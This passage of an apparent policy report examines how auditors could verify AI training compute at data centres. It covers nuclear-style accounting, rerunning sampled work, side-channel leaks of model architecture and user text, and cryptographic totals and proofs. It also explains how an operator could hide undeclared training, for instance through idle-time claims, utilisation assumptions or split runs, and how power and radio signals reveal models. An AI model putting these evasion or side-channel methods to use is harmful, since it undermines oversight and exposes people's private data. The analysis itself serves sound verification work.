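| Unexplained | 0.7 |

The last entry is about 1% of the total, or 10^24 FLOP at the H100's 16-bit peak and 40% utilisation. If 1% went unexplained every month for a year, it would add up to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. Each month's unexplained amount looks harmless on its own, so the auditor has to carry it forward from month to month.

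As in a plutonium plant, a fixed percentage becomes less reassuring as the site grows:

| Chips at the site | Unexplained share that could supply 10^25 FLOP in a year | Share that could supply 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.8% |

At a site with a million chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP could be hidden within the account's margin of error, even if the account were as accurate as the IAEA expects from a plutonium plant.

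### How many hours a declared job explains

Available chip-hours are easy to calculate, but an auditor also has to decide how many of them a declared job really needed. Baker and colleagues describe three ways of doing this with instruments outside the chip:

| Approach | What the auditor measures | What counts as explained |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Hours in which chips were active | The hours that the declared operations would take at a high utilisation |
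| Estimate operations | Operations, estimated from power and other readings | The declared operations, plus a limited allowance for recomputation |
| Match patterns | Hours in which chips were active | Hours whose power use or data traffic matches a verified job |

An auditor's assumption about efficiency can easily introduce an error far larger than 1%. The run of 10^26 FLOP used about 70 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If the auditor assumes that a competent developer would reach 50%, they will attribute only 56 million hours to the run, and an honest developer will have to account for another 14 million. If the auditor instead assumes 40% and the developer actually reached 50%, the run needed only 56 million hours but the auditor will attribute 70 million to it. The 14 million spare hours could supply 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation.

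Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor assume high utilisation, so that a developer can't free up hours for hidden work by running its chips more efficiently than expected. To limit false alarms, they suggest using the best utilisation achievable in practice and helping developers reach it. That help would mean giving away technology, which rival states may dislike.

Estimating operations avoids the assumption about efficiency, but the auditor must then account for recomputed activations. If the auditor makes no allowance for full recomputation, a quarter of an honest developer's operations would be unexplained. The auditor could ban recomputation, but Baker and colleagues expect this to make training substantially less efficient. Estimating operations works better for serving users than for training, because serving normally involves no recomputation. The power readings add further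 uncertainty, which was 13% even in the favourable test on two V100s.

Matching patterns looks like the most promising way to find hours that belong to no declared job, because it doesn't depend on converting hours to FLOP. The auditor would learn the expected pattern by running the job on similar trusted hardware. Researchers still have to find out whether a shorter job could produce the same pattern as the declared one. If it could, the auditor would need further measurements.

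Nobody appears to have measured the standard error of a data centre's account under any of these approaches. The IAEA based its 1% figure on operating experience at nuclear plants, and an AI inspectorate would need similar trials before it could set a defensible alarm threshold.

### Re-running some of the declared work

Nuclear inspectors check the operator's measurements by measuring a random sample of the material themselves, because false accounts can still balance. For chips, the equivalent is to rerun some of the declared work.

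Once the auditor has confirmed a sample of the entries in the registry that Scher and Thiergart propose, the data centre has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that this is difficult with most methods of classifying work.

To check a training run, the auditor repeats stretches of it between saved copies of the weights, as in Shavit's design. To check a model that serves users, the auditor reruns a random sample of prompts. The auditor can check a physics simulation much like a training run, by repeating the work between two saved states.

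A matching result shows that the declared program produces the declared output, but not that the operator ran the program in full. Baker and colleagues therefore want additional checks that would be hard to satisfy with fabricated records. The starting weights and the order of the training data should be verifiably random. The model should show signs of having memorised the data it was most recently trained on, and its weights shouldn't change abruptly between saved copies. Checks that need little computation, like the last one, should cover the whole run, because a random sample could miss a single break in it.

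The auditor also has to check that declared jobs are not inflated, since every extra operation accounts for more chip hours. This means looking for jobs declared twice and for calculations that contribute nothing to the result. Baker and colleagues consider the second the hardest to detect. Researchers have tested the available checks in only a few experiments.

Reproducing results exactly is a smaller obstacle. Chips can round differently when they add numbers in a different order, but Baker and colleagues think this is avoidable for finished models by using whole-number arithmetic, recording the random choices and rerunning prompts in the same groups. For training, the auditor would still have to tell hardware noise from a false record.

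#### How much to repeat

The cost depends heavily on how often the developer saves the weights. The declared training in the invented account used 34 million chip-hours, equivalent to 47,000 chips working for the whole 30 days. The IAEA's formula for the number of samples is:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here *N* is the number of stretches between saved copies, *D* is the number that are false, and *β* is the accepted chance of missing them all. If 1% of the stretches are false and the auditor wants a 95% chance of picking at least one, the results are:

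| Weights saved | Stretches in the run | Stretches to repeat | Chip-hours needed | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 720 | 251 | 11.9 million | 35% |
| Every minute | 43,200 | 299 | 235,000 | 0.7% |

If the developer saved a copy of the model every minute, a trusted cluster of about 330 H100s could do the work in a month. For a model with a trillion parameters, the copies would take up at least 86 petabytes. The drives would cost about $4 million at the price Baker and colleagues use, and saving so often could slow the training.

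### Where the comparison fails

Plutonium that goes missing still exists, so staff at THORP could still find and measure the liquid on the floor eight months later. An hour of computation leaves no such stock behind, so the equation for chips has no equivalent of the closing inventory. If nobody recorded the hour reliably at the time, an inspector can't go back and measure it. The trained model does remain, but it fits on a few drives and its owner can copy it.

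Idle time in a data centre's account corresponds to waste in a nuclear one. The IAEA warns that an operator can use unverified entries for waste and losses to adjust material unaccounted for (MUF) to any desired value. Because a chip that really was idle has no output to show, an operator can easily claim idle time, and the claim is hard to check afterwards. If the 3.8 million idle chip-hours in the invented account were spent training at 40% utilisation, they would have supplied 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP in a month.

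Idle hours should therefore count as explained only if there is positive evidence for them, such as a low power reading. At 100 W per idle chip, 3.8 million chip-hours use 0.4 GWh, compared with 2.7 GWh at full power. The difference could fall within the measurement uncertainty of a site meter that records about 70 GWh a month, but it would be obvious on meters attached to each server, which Baker and colleagues suggest for counting active hours.

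The danger posed by a given amount of computation is also not fixed. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics, whereas better algorithms can make the same amount of computation more useful, as War on the Rocks points out. If a new method needed only a third of the computation for the same result, the unexplained share that would cause concern at a site with 100,000 chips would fall from 0.8% to about 0.3%. A regulator would have to revise its "significant quantity" regularly, and the operator might reasonably object to a shrinking limit.

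Timing also differs. The IAEA plans its inspections around how long it would take to turn material into parts for a weapon, which it estimates at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. A trained model needs no such conversion, so the warning has to come during training.

A balanced account at a declared data centre can't rule out undeclared chips elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors found the same limit at declared plants. After undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered in some states, the IAEA began in 1993 to strengthen its ability to check whether declarations were complete, which led to a new model agreement in 1997.

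### Seals, cameras and slow connections

The IAEA supplements accountancy with containment and surveillance. Containment means walls, containers and other structures, usually fitted with seals, that stop anyone from reaching the material undetected. Some seals contain a loop of optical fibre and log every opening. Surveillance mostly means cameras. If the seals are intact and the cameras show nothing unusual, inspectors don't have to measure everything again, and they have some assurance about what happened between visits.

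These measures compensate for the weakness of the balance, because even if the accounts of an eight-tonne plant don't reveal a loss of 8 kg, someone still has to carry the material out of the building. But a broken seal doesn't prove a theft, so inspectors measure the material to determine whether any is missing.

Seals on server racks and cameras in the halls could do the same for the count of chips. They would be less useful for tracking computation, because an undeclared run can start without anyone opening a rack or carrying anything past a camera. The closest equivalent to containment is a physical limit on what the chips can do together. Scher and Thiergart propose putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections would be fast enough for users' prompts and answers but too slow for the updates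 that chips exchange in a large training run.

A rough calculation suggests that this limit could work even against training methods that communicate rarely. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, the group needs to send about 1 megabyte a second. One update for a trillion-parameter model, compressed as in the training of Covenant-72B, is about 27 GB. Sending it would take more than seven hours, but the method needs an update about every five minutes. The auditor could then check the connections and worry less about the 22 million chip-hours spent serving users. The limit would protect less against methods that exchange updates even less often, and it would be unsuitable for the chips doing declared training.

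Employees can also supplement the instruments, since large AI projects involve hundreds of them and some would know if the declared jobs were false. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant staff regularly visit an office secured by the inspectorate, so that a visit doesn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. They are unsure how well this would work if a government chose loyal staff and told each of them very little.

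#### What to do about a discrepancy

Some alarms will be false. An inspectorate that balanced the accounts of 20 sites every month would have 240 results a year. It could expect five or six false alarms a year with the threshold at two standard errors, and about one every three years with the threshold at three.

Baker and colleagues propose a series of responses. The auditor first asks for an explanation, then examines the doubtful jobs or chips more closely, perhaps by repeating more of the work. If that fails, the two sides could agree to more intrusive access, such as letting the auditor read the code. In an extreme case, the auditor could demand that the operator switch off the chips during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, switching off the example cluster for a week would cost about $34 million, so the parties would need to agree beforehand on how large a discrepancy would justify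 a shutdown.

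## What usage records reveal about customers

An operator may resist more intrusive access for legitimate reasons. The records that let an auditor measure a training run also describe the business of whoever used the chips, and finer records disclose more:

| Record | What an outsider could learn | Would the proposed meter keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly chip-hours | Spending and growth | Yes, as a sum of hourly records |
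| Hourly use | Demand from users, preparations for a launch | Yes |
| Job and cluster sizes | Research plans, how the developer splits up a model | Yes, through job codes and bytes sent |
| Readings every second | Type of work, sometimes which known model is running | Only as a hash; the operator keeps the readings |
| Power or radio signals, thousands of times a second | The model's architecture: its layers and their sizes | No, but an auditor's external probe might |
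| Choices inside the model for each token | The text itself | No |

### Chip-hours and job sizes

Suppose a start-up rents 2,000 H100s in April and 6,000 in June, so its monthly total rises from 1.4 million chip-hours to 4.3 million. A competitor who saw those totals could work out that, at $2 per chip-hour, the monthly bill had grown from about $2.9 million to $8.6 million, and might guess that the start-up had raised money.

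Hourly records also show when chips are busy. Chips that serve users are busiest when those users are awake, whereas training keeps chips steadily busy for weeks. If 4,096 of the start-up's chips work steadily for 40 days and then stop, a new model is probably close to release. At 40% utilisation, the competitor would estimate its training compute at 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The auditor wants the same figure, so any record detailed enough for the auditor would also reveal it if leaked.

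Job sizes give clues about a developer's research plans. A series of jobs on 8, 64 and 512 chips, for example, suggests that the developer is testing a method on small models before a large run. Network records can also give clues about a model's size, because chips exchange more data per training step when the model has more parameters. This requires records detailed enough to separate the steps, such as the switch records that Jiang and colleagues used, because an hourly total of bytes combines many steps.

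### Is one reading a second "privacy-preserving"?

Rahman and Tajdari call their nine telemetry signals privacy-preserving because the monitor never reads a model's weights, training data or hyperparameters (design choices such as the number of layers). Gargiulo and Kulp use the same term for such telemetry. A thief who stole these readings would not get a copy of the model or of anyone's text, but someone who has them may still be able to infer things the monitor never read. Rahman and Tajdari's own classifier detects training through this kind of inference.

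In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) inferred hyperparameters from two of the nine signals, power and temperature. They ran eight published language models on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, and took about seven readings a second for two minutes at a time. A classifier identified a model's family, out of four, with 89% accuracy on average. Within two of the families, it always distinguished the versions, which differed in the number of layers or attention heads (the parts of a transformer that compare tokens). It still identified families with about 89% accuracy when another job ran on the same GPU.

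The classifier only had to choose among models it had already seen, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could reconstruct a secret model this way. Rahman and Tajdari also read the signals only once a second. But larger models drew visibly more power and heated the chip faster over the two minutes, and slower readings would probably still show these differences.

Telemetry can also reveal something about users. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, studied models that compress earlier conversation into a fixed-size memory. The contents of that memory affect how much power the chip uses to process later text. On an A100 split between users, an unprivileged account read the power of the whole GPU and inferred the age of the person whose text the model had processed earlier. The account needed reference sessions for comparison and permission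 to send repeated requests to that person's session. The text came from a collection of synthetic authors. An ordinary meter's log would not meet these conditions by accident, but the experiment shows that a power reading can depend on private text.

"Content-free" would therefore be a more accurate term than "privacy-preserving". When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA, the company replied that customers with sensitive work should disable telemetry on split GPUs and in its confidential-computing mode. Metering could still work under that advice if the chip sent protected readings to an auditor without exposing them to other customers.

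### Recovering a model's architecture

Faster signals reveal much more. In 2022, Maia, Xiao and colleagues recovered the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable (*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*). Their sensor had to be almost touching the cable.

In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues used a radio antenna across a room to infer the designs of finished neural networks running on five models of consumer GPU. They trained their system on 2,560 randomly generated designs and tested it on 260 new ones. It identified the type of layer running at each moment with 97.6% accuracy and estimated settings such as layer size with 94.0% accuracy.

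On one of the GPUs, layer accuracy was about 87% at five metres but fell to 42% at seven. A concrete wall made little difference. Average layer accuracy was only 70.5% when the system had learned from a GPU of a different generation. Xiao and colleagues didn't test models spread over several GPUs, and they expect that doing so would require several antennas. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform in a hall with thousands of chips.

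A model's architecture is useful to an attacker even without the weights. Xiao and colleagues built substitute models from the recovered architectures, then altered images until the substitutes misclassified them. These images fooled the original models about 20 percentage points more often than images made with a mixture of standard architectures.

Stealing a model's weights is far harder. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, placed a probe over the exposed chip of a small single-board computer and recovered all 288 weights in one layer of a tiny network. This required control of the network's inputs and as many as a few hundred thousand recordings. They also recorded a desktop GPU from a metre away, through glass, as it ran a language model with a billion parameters. Using two million recordings and seven neighbouring weights they already knew, they ranked 5,106 possible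 values for an eighth. In three such tests, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. Horvath and colleagues say that the long-range attack is not yet practical and that metal shielding would stop it. However, the radio signal clearly showed how many tokens the model generated.

The hourly record proposed for chips contains none of these signals, but an auditor's probe that measures electrical current would reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp took their measurements at the power cables, as Maia and colleagues did. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier could work with thinned-out recordings, but even these held about 39,000 readings a second. Thinning the data that much may not protect the model's architecture, since Xiao and colleagues reconstructed the layers from radio signals reduced to about 10,000 readings a second. It would be safer for the probe to classify the work on site and discard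 the recording.

### Recovering text

Many large language models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a few of their subnetworks, called experts, to process each token. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested whether text can be recovered from only a list of the experts used for each token. They used an open model with 24 layers, which uses four of 32 experts in each layer. They trained a decoder on 100 million tokens of web text and the matching expert selections. On new passages of 32 tokens, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly.

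Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of about 201,000 takes only 18 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the expert choices contain up to 206 bits per token, although much of that reflects the surrounding text or repeats between layers.

The experiment started with a complete list of choices, which an attacker would first have to obtain. *MoEcho* (2025) describes one way to get part of this information, using NVIDIA's Nsight tool to see how much work each expert did. An auditor who used Nsight to check a model's size, as WAVE does, might therefore also collect information about users' text.

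Hourly counts should be safe from this kind of decoding. A chip that generates 2,000 tokens a second produces 7.2 million an hour, and the hourly total combines the expert choices for all of them. A log of every transfer between chips would be riskier, because developers often put different experts on different chips, so the destination of a transfer could reveal the choice of expert. Nuriyev and Kulp advise treating expert choices as just as sensitive as the text, which supports recording only total bytes over long intervals.

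### What happened with household smart meters

Household smart meters raised similar questions, even though they record only electricity use. In 2012, researchers at Münster University of Applied Sciences reported that readings every two seconds could reveal which film a household was watching, because a television's power use varies with the brightness of the picture. Readings every 15 minutes are too infrequent to identify a film but can show when people get up, go out and go to bed.

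In 2009 the Dutch senate refused to make smart meters compulsory, partly because of privacy concerns, and a later law let households decline them. Under Britain's original rules, a supplier could collect monthly readings for billing, daily readings unless the household objected, and half-hourly readings only if the household agreed.

Naperville, an Illinois city with its own electricity utility, recorded homes' electricity use every 15 minutes and stored the readings for up to three years. In 2018, a US federal appeals court held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment because the readings revealed what happened inside homes. The court allowed the practice because the city was collecting the data to run its grid, not to investigate crimes. But it warned that shorter intervals or easier police access could change its conclusion.

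The court treated inferences from the readings as a privacy matter, even though the meters recorded no conversations or images. Companies have weaker constitutional protection than households, so an AI regulator would probably have more freedom than Naperville did. It would still be sensible to apply the same limits on how often readings are taken, what they are used for and who can see them.

Combining customers' data protects their privacy less well for AI than for electricity. Colorado's utility regulator adopted a rule that let utilities release combined data only if it covered at least 15 customers and none accounted for 15% or more of the total. A data centre that trains models for one developer could not meet that standard.

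### Who might misuse the records

A cloud provider already sees its own customers' usage, and some providers compete with those customers in AI. If providers pooled their records to detect runs split between them, each could also learn about its rivals' customers. A chip maker with access to usage data could see which buyers depend most on its chips and charge them more. Someone who stole the records could sell news of an unannounced model to competitors or investors.

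Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to the broader fear that controls on chips would lead to surveillance of everyone. It compares chip controls with American controls on medicines such as Xanax, where factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections without much effect on most other people. This is a reasonable answer to the fear for people who own phones and laptops, but the plan it defends would also put the sizes of training runs in a public database, where competitors could read them.

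Confidentiality is hardest to protect when the records go to a foreign government. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. Even a series of summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, hiring data and publications, the reports could reveal when a new model is due. A government also has to consider what better analysis might extract from the same records years later. Nuriyev and Kulp's results show how that could happen. A simple decoder that looked at each token separately recovered 63.1% of tokens, and a more complex one later recovered 91.2% from the same kind of data.

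The argument is convincing for detailed records, but it doesn't apply to every improvement in assurance. Outside witnesses make a log harder to falsify without seeing its contents, and better calibration makes a total more accurate without making it more detailed. The conflict is greatest when an auditor needs to know what kind of work the chips did.

War on the Rocks proposes requiring "filterability", meaning that the system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. It acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is possible for AI computing against a determined state.

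### What the auditor gives up

Simpler restrictions can also reduce the exposure, but each makes some kind of check harder:

| Restriction | What it protects | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly totals instead of hourly ones | Launch preparations and daily demand | Evidence of when a chip changed jobs |
| A three-month delay | Current plans | Warning before a 29-day run ends |
| Detailed readings stay on site, and the auditor sees only samples | Most details of the work | The ability to search the whole fleet for a pattern |
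| Deletion after a year | Old work from better analysis later | The chance to look for newly discovered disguises |

Monthly records preserve the total amount of computation but make it harder to divide among customers. Suppose 16,384 H100s work for one customer for 20 days and another for 10. At 40% utilisation, they perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in the month. The first customer's share is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. If the operator claims the split was 17 days and 13, both claimed shares fall below the threshold. Hourly records would usually show when one job stopped and the next began.

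A delay matters mainly between rival states, which may want the agreement chiefly for early warning.

Keeping detailed readings on site looks like the best compromise, partly because it makes deletion more credible. Nobody can prove that foreign inspectors have destroyed every copy of a file, so a state that fears later analysis would do better to let them examine the readings at the data centre without taking copies.

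## Proving a total without showing the records

Inspectors who examine readings at the data centre still see some of the customer's activity. With cryptography, an auditor can learn only a run's total, or only that the total is below a threshold.

If the chips have signed their readings, then to prove a total the operator only has to prove that it added the readings correctly, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. Proving that the chips carried out the training the developer describes takes far more computation, and nobody has yet done so for a frontier model.

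### Adding hidden numbers

A commitment is a number that fixes a reading without revealing it. The chip calculates it from the reading and a random number, and the operator can later open it by disclosing both. In a Pedersen commitment, a common type, the two numbers are exponents:

commitment = g^(reading) × h^(random number), keeping only the remainder after division by a prime *p*

The numbers *g*, *h* and *p* are public. This example uses 2, 3 and 47. Three chips report a month's work in units of 10^20 FLOP:

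| Chip | Reading | Random number | Calculation | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 2^5 × 3^2 = 288 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 2^4 × 3^3 = 432 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 2^6 × 3^1 = 192 | 4 |

Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the product of the commitments is a commitment to the sum of the readings. Here 6 × 9 × 4 = 216, which leaves a remainder of 28. The operator announces that the readings add up to 15 and the random numbers to 6. The auditor calculates 2^15 × 3^6, gets the same remainder, and accepts the total without learning how much each chip did.

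With numbers this small, an operator could cheat by trial and error, since a total of 14 and a random number of 0 also give 28. *Performance Analysis of Secure and Private Billing Protocols for Smart Metering* describes real commitments with a prime of at least 2,048 bits. At that size, no known method could find another matching pair on an ordinary computer. A future quantum computer might, which would let an operator forge totals. It still couldn't recover the readings, because every possible reading fits the commitment with some random number. That should reassure a state that fears later analysis of its records.

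The chip has to sign the commitment itself, or the operator could commit to whatever readings it liked. If the chips' records contain lifetime totals, the auditor needs only two commitments per chip for a run that occupied the same chips throughout. Dividing the second commitment by the first gives a commitment to the difference between the two totals.

### Proving that the total is below a threshold

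A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. One type, the range proof, shows that a hidden number lies between two limits.

Suppose the three chips may do at most 20 units of work. The operator has to prove that the unused allowance, 20 − 15 = 5, isn't negative, without disclosing it:

1. The auditor calculates a commitment to the allowance by dividing 2^20 by the commitment to the total. The remainder of 2^20 is 6, and 17 × 28 also leaves 6, so the answer is 17.
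2. The operator writes 5 in binary, as 0101, and publishes a commitment to each digit: 3, 18, 27 and 12.
3. The auditor raises these to the powers 8, 4, 2 and 1 and multiplies the results. The remainder is 17, so the digits add up to the allowance.
4. The operator proves that each digit is 0 or 1, without revealing which.

For the last step, the auditor sends a random number for each digit. The operator splits it into two parts, one for the claim that the digit is 0 and one for the claim that it is 1. The operator can fake an answer for the false claim by choosing that claim's part in advance. The auditor's number then determines the other part, which the operator can answer only if the other claim is true.

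If the total had been 22, the allowance would have been −2. Exponents in this example repeat every 23, so −2 is equivalent to 21, and four binary digits can't represent a number above 15. The operator therefore couldn't have completed the proof. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, counted individually, 87 binary digits are enough, and the proof would be a few tens of kilobytes.

The auditor still has to know which commitments to multiply, and this reveals how many chips took part. To hide that number, every chip at the site could issue a commitment for the run, with a reading of zero if the chip did no work on the run. Answers can also leak information when combined. An auditor who gets the total for 100,000 chips, and then for all but one of them, can subtract to find the reading of the chip left out. Ten yes-or-no answers about different thresholds can narrow the possible totals to about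 a thousandth of their original range. The rules should therefore fix the groups of chips and the thresholds in advance.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation is another way to obtain a total. Each pair of chips agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one chip adds to its reading and the other subtracts. Suppose the mask for A and B is 27, for A and C 12, and for B and C 58. The chips keep only the last two digits:

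| Chip | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 27 + 12 | 44 |
| B | 4 − 27 + 58 | 35 |
| C | 6 − 12 − 58 = −64 | 36 |

The three numbers add up to 115. The last two digits, 15, are the correct total because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

If C fails before sending its number, the auditor has 44 + 35 = 79, which isn't the total for A and B because the masks they shared with C haven't cancelled. A and B can disclose those masks, 12 and 58, and the auditor can subtract them to get the correct total, 9. But if C's number was only late, the auditor can use the disclosed masks to learn that C's reading was 6. To prevent this, each chip usually adds a second mask of its own. The other chips hold shares of the information needed to remove either kind of mask, but for any one chip they release the shares for only one kind.

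Failures would be routine in the example cluster, which might have 48 a day. The cluster would also have about five billion pairs of chips. Pairing chips only within groups of 100 would reduce this to five million, but the auditor would then see a total for each group.

Commitments therefore look better for auditing one operator, which can usually see its own chips' readings anyway. Masks would be more useful to cloud providers trying to detect a run that a customer has split between them. Each provider could submit a masked figure for that customer, and the sum would show whether the run had crossed a threshold without revealing each provider's sales to its competitors. This needs at least three providers, because with only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

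### The precedent in electricity billing

Cryptographers worked out much of this for household electricity meters. A utility that charges different prices at different times normally needs to know how much a household used in each period. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (Rial and Danezis, 2010) describes a system in which the meter signs its readings and the utility signs its prices. The household calculates the bill on its own device and proves in zero knowledge that the amount is correct. The utility never sees the readings, and it can change its prices without modifying the meter.

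A bill is the sum of each reading multiplied by its price, and the same arithmetic would suit a counting rule for AI chips. If a regulator counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, those weights would replace the prices. Raising a commitment to the power of a weight multiplies the hidden reading by that weight, so the auditor could apply the rule without opening any commitments.

Simple sums of this kind take little computing time. OWASP's *Engineering privacy-friendly computations* (2014), a set of slides, puts the computation for Britain's electricity bills at 12 days on one processor core. Tariffs that change once a household passes a certain level of use need more elaborate proofs.

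The original system covered one household's bill, not a total across meters. Rial, Danezis and Kohlweiss later extended the model to a user who receives readings from several meters, which is closer to the situation of an operator with many chips. Other researchers worked with a manufacturer to implement private aggregation on a production electricity meter. These results are good evidence that the cryptography is practical on cheap devices, but weaker evidence about security against an AI developer, which would have much more to gain from altering a meter than a household does.

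### Proving which model wrote a reply

A total proved without revealing the records can show how many operations the chips recorded, but not what those operations were for. Researchers can now prove that a particular large model produced a particular reply.

On 2 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a prototype called FlashProve, which it built with researchers at institutions including EPFL and MIT. A model's provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. It can then supply a proof with each reply, and a customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

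The researchers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparing the model | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
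| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| GPU time, compared with running the model normally | 72 times overall, 94 times at the heaviest load |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. At FlashProve's speed, proving 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds of GPU time.

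Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison in the last row is with the time a model takes to read a prompt. Writing a reply normally takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the ratio for a whole service would probably be lower.

#### What a FlashProve proof covers

FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Ordinary services use floating-point numbers, and rounding can change which token the model chooses. Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser test.

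By default, a proof also checks only one generated token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) adds that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their answers, and that a provider can cut a reply short and pass it off as complete. Solberg's own system checks the whole reply, including the sampling. It proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. But each proof reveals a little about the model, and about 19,000 of them could expose the weights, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public.

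Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid the problem of whole numbers by checking random samples of the floating-point work that the provider actually did. At the default setting, a provider could falsify just under half of the work and still pass. Limiting false work to less than a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315. Song's most complete reported test used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of the overhead for frontier models.

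#### Use in a compute audit

Proofs of inference could help an auditor check the chip-hours that a data centre attributes to serving users. The invented monthly account lists 22 million of these. If proving the work takes 72 times as many chip-hours as doing it, proving all of it would take 1.6 billion. Proving a random thousandth would take 1.6 million, adding about 7% to the original 22 million. Rerunning the same sample would take only 22,000 chip-hours, but both sides would have to trust the computers that held the weights. Cankaya prefers reruns on isolated machines for now and treats zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature.

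A proof of a reply also doesn't measure what the chips did. According to Song, it shows that the operator has a valid record of the calculation, whichever GPU carried it out. An operator could prove every reply it sent and still train a model on other chips.

### Proving the training itself

Training is harder to prove because the proof must also cover how the model's parameters changed, over hundreds of thousands of steps. Baker and colleagues put the overhead of existing methods at about 500,000 times the cost of training. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a design that they estimate would add only 2–10% to the developer's costs. It would work as follows:

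1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the training procedure, the data, the starting weights and a cap on total FLOP. The procedure stays secret.
2. The auditor picks random items of data, and the developer proves that it has carried out one training step on them.
3. During the run, the GPUs hash some of their intermediate results at every step, while devices on the network hash the traffic between servers.
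4. The auditor picks a step and some of the numbers in it. The developer repeats the step and proves that those numbers match the hashes and follow from the declared calculation.
5. Each proof adds the step's FLOP to a running total and fails if the total exceeds the cap.

The saving comes from letting GPUs do the calculation and proving only a sample of the results. If 1% of the entries in a table of results are wrong, the chance that a check of 4,605 entries misses every error is about 10^−20. That figure applies to a table the auditor has chosen to check, and the auditor would also have to sample enough steps to include a false one.

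#### How firm the estimate is

Most of the 2–10% comes from making training exactly repeatable, so that a rerun gives the same numbers. This added 1.6–8.2% for a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues apply that range to a 405-billion-parameter model, but their estimate leaves out a difficulty with tensor parallelism, in which several chips share each calculation. Making tensor parallelism repeatable currently reduces the bandwidth between the chips by 64–89% for large transfers. The researchers propose new software to avoid this loss, but until someone writes it, their estimate looks optimistic for the largest runs.

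The proof itself is the greatest uncertainty. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust a model's parameters, for a million parameters or more. They presumably mean in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use, because they also cite VeriLoRA. It uses simplified arithmetic to prove steps of light fine-tuning on models of up to 13 billion parameters, and takes about 250 seconds per step. At that rate, proving the example run's 334,000 steps would take more than two and a half years, even before accounting for the much larger model and batches of a frontier run.

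They list 13 open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training at several data centres, or mixtures of experts, which many of the largest models now use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Birmingham have also discussed proving how much computation went into training.

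Like Shavit's transcripts, even a complete version wouldn't replace the chips' meters, because it calculates FLOP from the declared procedure and misses any work outside the declared run.

### Trusted hardware that answers yes or no

A simpler option is to add up the readings inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor. The chips would encrypt their signed readings so that only this environment could read them. Attestation would show the auditor which program was running there. The program would check the signatures, add up the readings, compare the total with the threshold and release only "yes" or "no".

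An ordinary server processor with a protected area could do the addition, which takes very little computing. But the auditor would have to trust more than the mathematics, because attestation, as Song notes, relies on the chip maker's keys and firmware and on the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks. A flaw in any of these could let an operator read the records or forge the total. Rival states would probably prefer commitments, which don't require either side to trust a processor with the sum.

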